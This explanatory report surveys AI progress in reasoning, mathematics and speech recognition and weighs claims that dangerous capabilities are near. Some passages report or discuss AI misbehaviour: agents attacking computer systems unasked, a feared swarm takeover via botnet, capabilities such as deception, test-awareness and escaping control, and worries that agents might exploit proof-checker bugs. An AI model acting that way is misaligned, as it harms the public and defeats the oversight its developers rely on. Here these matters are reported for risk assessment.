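# How fast AI is improving in speech, vision and reasoning, and whether new dangerous capability levels are near

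## What does the claim say, and what must one know to judge it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as translating a sentence or reading an X-ray. For most of the field's history, each AI system did one job, such as playing chess or sorting mail. Today's leading systems are general-purpose, so a single one can hold a spoken conversation, describe a photograph, write a computer program and work on a research problem in mathematics. Almost a billion people were using such systems by the end of 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science involving more than 100 experts.

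Many researchers, and the heads of some AI companies, hold that these systems are improving faster and faster, and that they will soon reach, or have already reached, levels of ability that could cause severe harm. People who argue about this are often arguing about different parts of it, so it helps to take the claim apart:

1. AI matches people in speech, vision, language and reasoning.
2. Its progress is speeding up.
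3. The trend will continue.
4. Some levels of ability are dangerous, meaning that a system at such a level could contribute to severe harm if nobody applied safeguards.
5. Those levels are near.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. Side-by-side tests can show whether AI matches people. Showing that progress is speeding up takes a series of measurements over time, and the rate of improvement must itself rise, because AI can improve quickly at a steady rate. Whether the trend will continue depends on what drives it (money, chips, data, ideas) and on whether any of these runs short. How dangerous an ability is depends largely on things outside the computer, such as what a would-be attacker lacks and whether AI can supply it. Judging whether new dangerous abilities are near requires a forecast.

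The steps also depend on each other less than they seem to. A system that broke into banks' computers could be dangerous even if it failed at most things people do. Steady progress would reach the same levels as accelerating progress, only later. And someone can accept that an ability would be dangerous but think it is fifty years away.

### The basic concepts

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Nearly all leading models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers to one another. Researchers call these units neurons because they loosely resemble those in the brain. Bengio and colleagues explain in the safety report that the first layers of an image network might pick out edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

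Suppose a neuron receives the numbers 2 and 3. It multiplies the 2 by 0.5 and the 3 by −1, adds 4, and passes on the result, 1 − 3 + 4 = 2. Most real neurons also apply a simple rule before passing the result on, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The numbers 0.5, −1 and 4 are the neuron's parameters. They determine its output for any input, and a large model has billions of parameters.

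Training is the process that sets the parameters. If the right answer was 3, the neuron's output of 2 was too low by 1. The training program changes each parameter slightly, in the direction that shrinks the error and in proportion to the input that parameter acts on. With a step size of 0.05, the 0.5 becomes 0.6, the −1 becomes −0.85 and the 4 becomes 4.05. The output for the same input is now 2.7. Training a large model repeats this kind of correction over billions or trillions of examples. No programmer writes down the rules of grammar or what a cat looks like, which is one reason a new model can surprise the people who built it.

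Text, sound and images must become numbers before a network can handle them. Software first cuts them into tokens, which are pieces of words, slices of sound or patches of an image. The word "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful", each with its own number in a long list. Developers also measure training data in tokens. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the public internet holds roughly ten trillion tokens of high-quality text.

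Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. The neuron above needed four operations: two multiplications and two additions. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, a 1 with 26 zeros after it. A person doing one operation per second would need more than 200 million times the age of the universe to do that many. Developers train these models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

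To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it has almost no room left to show improvement. It is hard to tell which of two models is better, for example, if they score 97 and 98 out of 100. By late 2025, leading models scored above 90% on a benchmark of undergraduate-level questions in subjects from chemistry to law. FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by mathematicians, was far from saturated. The best systems scored under 2% on it at its release in 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 25% the following year. Saturation makes the pace of progress harder to judge, because scores that level off just below 100% may reflect only the limit of the test.

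A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was the leading language model of 2023 but would not count as a frontier model today.

An agent is a model set up to take many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a command line. If asked about a trip to Vienna, a chatbot writes an itinerary, while an agent can look up the trains, compare prices, book seats and try another site when the first one fails. A reader may catch a wrong sentence from a chatbot, but an agent's error may be a purchase or a deleted file. Bengio and colleagues rate agents as riskier because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

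### Who has made the claim, and in what words

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues made an early form of the claim in May 2023, writing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that further progress "could lead to capabilities that pose extreme risks". The 21 authors came from the AI companies Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and from several universities and research institutes. By "extreme" they meant tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable harm to the social and political order. They listed nine dangerous capabilities that a model might have: attacking computer systems, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, awareness of its own situation (such as whether it is being tested), and escaping its developer's control and making copies of itself. A developer might produce such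 capabilities unintentionally, because frontier models had repeatedly shown abilities that nobody had foreseen.

Shevlane and colleagues also separated what a model can do from what it tends to do. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it pursued aims its developers did not intend. They argued at length that some abilities are dangerous, but they assumed further progress was likely and gave no date.

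*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, states that "Extinction risks could occur very soon." Its support for this is a remark by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, that without precautions, AI systems beyond human control could emerge in "as little as a few years." That is a lower bound rather than a forecast, and the paper describes the frontier models of 2023 as not yet powerful enough to pose such a risk.

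*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024), made the fullest of the early arguments for continued progress. Investment in training the leading models was tripling every year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these rates give about ten times as much effective training each year. Technology companies had the cash to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. The group saw no "fundamental reason" for progress to stop at human level, given that AI had already overtaken people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold. Nobody knew how long the missing abilities would take, they wrote, but society had to take seriously the possibility that systems would outperform people in many critical domains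 "within the current decade or the next".

All three of these papers from 2023 are now out of date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), judges that the models of that time could not act as agents in any coherent way. He likens slowing down AI in 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

The 2026 safety report, which Bengio chaired, covers evidence published before December 2025. It makes a milder claim than most and describes capabilities as "improving rapidly but unevenly". Leading systems equalled or beat experts on many standard tests but still miscounted the objects in a picture. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and his colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities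 needed to escape human control altogether. They found that experts agreed little about how AI would progress by 2030, and that anything from a stall to a sharp acceleration was still plausible.

In 2026 the heads of AI companies made stronger claims. In June Amodei wrote that frontier models already posed very real risks to computer security, that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". By September, according to Amodei, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. That same month ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported that the chiefs of both Anthropic and OpenAI had warned of "serious" risks. In November Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after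 domain".

Amodei's statements are best treated as a reason to look for measurements. He can see models and internal data that outsiders cannot, but he also runs a company that sells AI and may gain when people think it powerful. He acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype. However, the essays also call for legal limits on how fast companies like his may improve their models, which would be unusual in a pure sales pitch.

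### Three meanings of "imminent"

The word covers at least three different assertions, and evidence for one of them may do little for the others.

"Imminent" can mean within months. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, Amodei worried that in "6–12 months" a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Counted from September 2026, that window runs from March to September 2027. His worry is conditional on abilities growing while the tendency to misbehave stays about as bad as it was. A narrower example is Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" one of the thresholds that AI companies set for their own models, the one for AI-driven acceleration of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it already has.

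"Near" can also mean within a few years. In its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic expected a profound change in what AI systems can do "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly by 2030. In January 2026 the news site Semafor reported Amodei's view that world-transforming AI could be two years away. Dates make a forecast easier to test, but "possibly" and "could" make these forecasts harder to prove wrong.

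The last meaning is that dangerous AI is close enough for preparation to start now, which can be judged without knowing when it will arrive. Bengio and colleagues argued for this in 2023 on the grounds that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. Suppose, for example, that safeguards take five years to build, that they work, and that going without them would cost 100 times as much as building them. Then building should start once the chance of dangerous AI within five years passes 1%, so even someone who puts that chance at only 5% should begin now.

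The weak point is the assumption that early safeguards work. Acting too soon can entrench useless or even harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" in the safety report. The 2023 paper partly addresses it by proposing rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set milestones and relax if progress slows. Such rules don't require predicting when AI will reach a milestone, but they work only if tests can reliably show that it has.

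### The main doubts

Test results may be misleading. A model's training data may have included the test questions, and systems that do well in controlled tests often do worse on real work, a mismatch that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". The problem is serious enough that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, has begun auditing benchmarks, as Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*.

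The trend could also change. The safety report cites passenger aircraft as a precedent for AI progress stalling, because their speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. It also cites an opposite precedent, DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones.

Finally, a dangerous ability does not always lead to harm. Shevlane and colleagues conceded in a footnote that even well-resourced terrorist groups set on causing extreme harm often fail. Much also depends on safeguards and on how carefully developers train and test their models, as Amodei stresses. A model can therefore have a dangerous ability and still pose little risk. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's account of the risks from automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section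 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

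## How do language models work, and how did they learn to reason?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Models write essays, computer programs and mathematical proofs this way, one token at a time. The models of 2026 still work like this, but since 2022 developers have found ways to make them work through a problem before answering it.

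### From text to a prediction

The network first replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, used vectors of 12,288 numbers. Training sets these numbers along with the other parameters, and tokens with similar uses end up with similar vectors. The network also needs information about word order, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same tokens.

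At this stage "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" as in "bank loan". An operation called attention changes this by mixing information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, a network built around attention. Nearly all language models now follow this design.

For every token, the network calculates three further vectors. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful to this token, the key represents the kind that the token can supply, and the value is the information itself. Attention combines them with this formula:

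Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row, and d is the number of entries in a key. QKᵀ scores each pairing of a query with a key by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Dividing the scores by √d prevents long vectors from producing scores so large that one token takes almost all the weight and training stalls.

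For example, in the three tokens "muddy river bank", the query for "bank" might be (1, 2, 0, 1). These numbers are invented, and a real query has far more of them.

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| muddy | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |
| river | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (3, 0) |
| bank | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 2) |

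For "river", the score is 1×0 + 2×2 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 4. The weighted sum of the three values is 0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (3, 0) + 0.09 × (1, 2), or about (2.3, 0.2). If the first number stood for water and the second for money, "bank" would have started out mostly about money, at (1, 2), and ended up almost entirely about water. The numbers in a real model rarely have such clear meanings.

The network adds this result to the token's old vector and passes the sum through ordinary neurons. It then repeats these steps in the next layer. GPT-3 had 96 layers, each with 96 parallel attention operations. After the final layer, the network uses the last token's vector to score every token in the vocabulary, which for GPT-3 had 50,257 tokens. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

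Developers set the parameters mainly through pretraining, in which the network predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of existing text. The error on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If p is 0.5, the error is 0.69, and if p is 0.01, it is 4.6. Training lowers the average error, called the loss, which falls fairly predictably as developers add compute and data.

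To get a very low loss, a model must learn more than grammar. The text "17 × 24 =" should continue with 408, so parameters that capture some arithmetic will predict it better. Pretraining produces a base model, which encodes a lot of knowledge but only continues text. It may follow an exam question with more exam questions instead of an answer. Further training on examples of helpful answers turns it into something like a chatbot.

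### What developers added for reasoning

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token, so if it has to answer a hard problem straight away, it does no more calculation than for an easy one. Writing out the steps allows more calculation, because each token adds another pass through the network, and attention lets later tokens use the intermediate results. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, the model can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add the two.

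Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google showed how much writing out the steps helps in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They put eight worked examples before each question. On a benchmark of school word problems, this raised the score of Google's largest model from 18% to 57% with no further training. Small models gained little or nothing because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical.

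OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a selective American school mathematics exam at the first attempt, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI gave few details of its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published far more in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek raised a base model's score on the same exam from 15.6% to 71% using only reinforcement learning, in which the model was rewarded when an automatic check found its answer correct. DeepSeek gave this version of the model no examples of reasoning to copy. During training, the model's reasoning grew longer and it began to go back over its own steps.

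In one step of such training, the model might have to find how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but six numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Suppose the model subtracts the six a quarter of the time and otherwise answers 53.

1. The model writes four answers, each with its working: 53, 47, 53 and 53.
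2. A program compares them with 47. The correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.
3. The average reward is 0.25. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, which gives 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.
4. The training program changes the parameters to make the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If these two methods were the model's only options, a step size of 1 would raise the chance of the correct one from 25% to about 33%.

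DeepSeek's version also divides the advantages by the spread of the rewards and limits how far a single step can move the probabilities. When all the answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so training needs problems that the model already solves some of the time. The check covers only the final answer, so working that contains two mistakes that cancel out still earns the full reward.

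Reasoning models also improve when they use more compute to answer a question. The simplest way is to let them reason for longer. Another is to sample many answers and take the most common one. If a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and its errors are independent, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Sampling 64 answers per problem raised o1's score on the exam from 74% to 83%. By 2026 companies were running thousands of agents on one problem.

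### What reasoning models proved in 2026

The first well-known problem that AI solved was the unit distance conjecture, in May. It concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points form four such pairs when arranged as a unit square, and five when arranged as two unit equilateral triangles that share a side. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that some arrangements have more pairs than the conjecture allows. The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

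In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture was that any map built from polynomials that changes volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere can be reversed by another polynomial map. They found a map of three-dimensional space for which this fails. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the announcement was 216 characters long. Problems like this suit AI well because a counterexample can be very hard to find but easy to check.

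Most of the later proofs were too long to check by eye, so mathematicians relied on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean reduces the need for repeated checking by hand. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from something already proved. People still have to check that the final theorem means what they think it means.

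The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. OpenAI announced on 8 September that AI had settled the problem. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case the official problem allows. According to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. A single agent would have needed up to a century of continuous work.

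People had already done much of the groundwork. At about the same time, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released blowup proofs for related fluid equations, also with a smooth force and in Lean. They followed an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained that this approach repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow, and the slower motion amplifies each set of ripples until those ripples take over. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his and Alpöge's unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The theorem is undisputed, but there is still disagreement about how much of the discovery AI made alone.

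On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster made heavy use of AI to prove blowup with no outside force. They computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. This proof also has a Lean version.

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the same day. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to nearly all complex numbers s. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only on the line where the real part of s is 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how accurately a simple formula can estimate the number of primes below a given size. An unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's model, had earlier raised the proven minimum share of zeros on this line from 41.6% to 67.2%, writing 31 million tokens over two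 sessions. The November proof covers all of them, as well as the zeros of a wider family of functions (the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis). Alpöge chose the approach and credits Claude with much of the last stage of the work.

The proof consisted only of 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, after volunteers confirmed that the code compiled, that its theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis word for word, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one of the checkers took less than half an hour.

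Joachim Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* why it helps to use several proof checkers. AI had become very good at finding bugs in them, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner had never seen an agent try this unasked, but had built a checker that is formally proven never to accept a false proof, and the Riemann proof passed it.

Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof than to become certain it is correct. Frank Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it would fill about 60,000 pages if written out as ordinary mathematics. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and six checkers accepted the short version. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof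 of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page draft guide for human readers, but it leaves thirteen of the key statements unproved. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked this result as the least digested of those announced the same day.

In December, an internal Claude model solved the invariant subspace problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that any linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space maps at least one line into itself, which lets mathematicians break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces. The problem is whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space of infinite lists of numbers that still has lengths and angles. Specifically,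 it is whether every bounded transformation, meaning one that stretches lengths by at most some fixed factor, maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. The model constructed one that does not, so the answer is no. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch, and three checkers accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces, which mattered because mathematicians had known of such transformations in the more general Banach spaces for decades.

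*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. These results make it hard to deny that AI can do original mathematics at the highest level, but they are weaker evidence about its abilities in most other fields, because mathematics and programming have automatic checks. Reinforcement learning needs such checks, and agents can use them to discard bad ideas with little effort. Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

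### Does the training add ability?

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning on checkable answers teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared trained models with their base models. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher when k was 1, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when k reached the dozens or hundreds.

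Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%, while the trained model solves A on 90% and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 16%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly made the model more likely to use methods it already had, and that it lost some rarer ones. This fits how the training update is calculated, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong.

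One objection to this finding is that a model given many attempts can get the right answer by luck. The answers in the school exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues counted an attempt only if its working was correct too, and on several tests the trained models then kept their lead even when the models had many attempts. This doesn't refute the finding, because Yue and colleagues had read some of the working by hand and found valid solutions. They also saw the same pattern in programming tasks, where a lucky guess is far less likely.

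Others replied that the training runs had been too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. They reported in *ProRL* (2025) that it solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the base model had been weakest. The result of Yue and colleagues therefore seems accurate for the training they tested, but unreliable for predicting what longer training can do.

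For long tasks, the distinction between drawing out an existing ability and teaching a new one matters less than it seems. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a base model gets each step right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about 1 in 10⁴⁶, so no practical number of attempts would make success likely. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 37%. Training that only made each step more reliable would, in a sense, have drawn out an existing ability, but nobody could have used that ability before.

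### Does written reasoning break down on harder puzzles?

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that it does. They gave models puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

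On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, both kinds of model scored zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write out less of their reasoning, although they were well short of their output limit. Giving them the correct procedure barely helped. The Apple team took this as evidence of a basic limit on these models' ability to reason.

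Alex Lawsen answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short comment written with Claude and partly in jest. A fifteen-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves to solve, and listing them all can exceed the length limit on a model's answer. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, models wrote a correct one. Some of the team's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, and the models had scored zero for not solving them.

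The criticism of the river crossings holds up better than the rest. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the river crossing and Tower of Hanoi tests. When they used only solvable river crossings, a model solved very large ones. But models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, where the solution takes only 255 moves and fits well within the limit.

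However, small errors can cause a sudden collapse without a sudden loss of reasoning. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would finish the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the fifteen-disk puzzle essentially never. Such a model needs a way to catch its mistakes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues split a twenty-disk puzzle into single moves, had several agents vote on each, and completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. People had designed the split and provided the procedure, so this demonstrates reliability more than insight, and the proofs of 2026 needed both. Small errors don't explain as well why the models of 2025 wrote less as the puzzles got harder, so that observation by the Apple team stands. But the collapse has not held up as a general limit on what AI can reason about.

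### Learning from experience

People get better at a job by doing it, but a language model's parameters normally stop changing when its training ends. After that, it can use what it learns only if the information is in its input text, which can include its own notes. If models can't learn much this way, they may stay weak at work that takes months to master, even as each new generation starts out more capable.

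Epoch AI built a benchmark called EBR-bench to test whether models improve with practice. A model repeatedly plays Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness, and takes notes as it goes. If it learns from its mistakes, it should score higher in later games. Epoch AI chose this game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it consists almost entirely of cards and so requires little spatial reasoning (*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*). Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found little evidence that any model improved.

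By October, GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, was getting a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a researcher's page that lists recent reports. The same page says that frontier models could barely win another card game, Slay the Spire, some months earlier, and now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. But a new model that plays better than an old one has not necessarily learned anything by playing. Practice also can't raise a perfect score, so testing whether a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra learns from playing requires a harder game.

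## How do machines listen and speak?

The models described so far read and write text. A system that holds a spoken conversation must also turn sound into tokens and tokens back into sound, quickly enough that the other person doesn't think the connection has dropped.

### From sound to tokens and back

Sound consists of rapid changes in air pressure. A microphone measures the pressure thousands of times a second, and the list of measurements is the waveform. At 24,000 measurements a second, a three-second question produces 72,000 numbers. If the same person asks the question again, nearly all the numbers will be different.

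Many speech recognisers first convert the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. Software cuts the waveform into short overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long, and calculates the strength of each frequency in each slice. An "s" shows up as a smear at high frequencies, and a vowel as a few bands whose positions distinguish "ee" from "ah". These patterns vary much less than the waveform, so a network can learn to match them with text. But a spectrogram's entries can take any value, while a language model picks each token from a fixed list.

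A neural audio codec turns sound into tokens of that kind. Its encoder compresses the waveform into tokens, and its decoder rebuilds the waveform from them. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes a codec called Mimi, which the French laboratory Kyutai built for a speech model also called Moshi.

Mimi's encoder turns every 80 milliseconds of sound, or 1,920 measurements, into one vector. It then describes the vector using codebooks, which are numbered lists of standard vectors. Suppose, to keep the example small, that the vector is the single number 7.3:

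1. The first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The nearest entry is 5, which leaves 2.3.
2. The second contains −2, 0 and 2. The nearest entry is 2, which leaves 0.3.
3. The third contains −0.3, 0 and 0.3. The nearest entry is 0.3, which leaves nothing.

Three lists of three entries can describe 27 different values this way. Mimi has eight codebooks with 2,048 entries each. Seven of them form a chain of corrections like the one above and capture details such as the speaker's voice. Training pushes the remaining codebook to capture the speech sounds that make up the words.

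Choosing one of 2,048 entries takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. Mimi therefore needs

12.5 frames per second × 8 codebooks × 11 bits = 1,100 bits per second.

The raw waveform, at 16 bits per measurement, needs 24,000 × 16 = 384,000 bits per second, about 350 times as many.

Mimi still produces 100 tokens for each second of speech, while three or four text tokens can represent a second of spoken English. To handle this many tokens, Moshi splits the work between two transformers. A large one runs once per 80-millisecond frame, and a small one produces the tokens within the frame. Moshi also predicts the matching text just before producing each stretch of sound, which greatly improved the quality of its sentences. Mimi's decoder then turns the audio tokens into a waveform for the loudspeaker.

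### How accurately do machines transcribe speech?

The standard measure is the word error rate:

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose someone says "I need to be in Leeds by nine tonight" and the recogniser writes "I need be in leads by nine to night". It deleted "to" and substituted "leads" for "Leeds". Writing "to night" for "tonight" counts as a substitution and an insertion. That makes four errors in nine words, or 44%, although most readers would understand the sentence. The measure gives every error the same weight, so dropping "not" from "do not cancel my flight" counts as only one error in five words. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser inserts enough extra words.

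In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its speech recogniser had reached human parity, with the same 5.9% error rate as professional transcribers on Switchboard, a collection of phone calls between American strangers. IBM then found that careful transcribers could get down to 5.1%, which Microsoft's system matched in August 2017. The claims were reasonable for those recordings but didn't apply much more widely. On calls between friends and relatives, IBM's transcribers had an error rate of 6.8% and its recogniser 10.3%.

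Newer systems showed the same unevenness. In mid-2025 Canary-Qwen, a leading speech recogniser from Nvidia, got about 1.6% of words wrong in clearly read audiobooks and about 10% in recordings of meetings. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) reports that error rates have kept falling and many established speech benchmarks are close to saturation, but something about talking to these systems still feels off.

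Speech systems can perform much worse with some accents. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues found that recognisers from five large companies averaged error rates of 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Those systems are now obsolete, but *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing clear American speech with a range of accents lowered the score of xAI's voice agent on customer-service tasks by 38%. The score of Google's agent barely fell, so developers can evidently avoid much of the problem.

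Speech recognition has also improved for languages with few recordings and transcripts to train on. In November 2025 Meta released a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, which got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of them. It did worse in the other 350 or so, and a 10% error rate for characters usually means a higher one for words. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new voice model may also have a foreign accent or lack fluency when speaking some languages.

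### One model or three?

Even a perfect transcript leaves out part of what a person communicates. "I'm fine" reads the same whether the speaker is cheerful or close to tears. This is a weakness of the older design for voice assistants, which ChatGPT's original voice mode used. A speech recogniser transcribes what the user says, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud.

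The chain is also slow because each program adds a delay. Défossez and colleagues put the usual total at several seconds. In conversations across ten languages, people took an average of only 0.23 seconds to reply. Moshi, which handles speech in a single model, responds in about 0.2 seconds and can in principle use the speaker's tone.

A single model also has drawbacks. Models trained only on speech tend to have little factual knowledge and reason badly, which is why Kyutai built Moshi on top of a text model. Even so, Moshi scores only 4.4% on a benchmark of spoken reasoning questions. A model that replies within a fifth of a second also has no time to write out long reasoning first. A chain is easier to repair and improve, because a developer can read the transcript to find where an error arose and can swap in a better language model without changing the rest.

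### Listening while speaking

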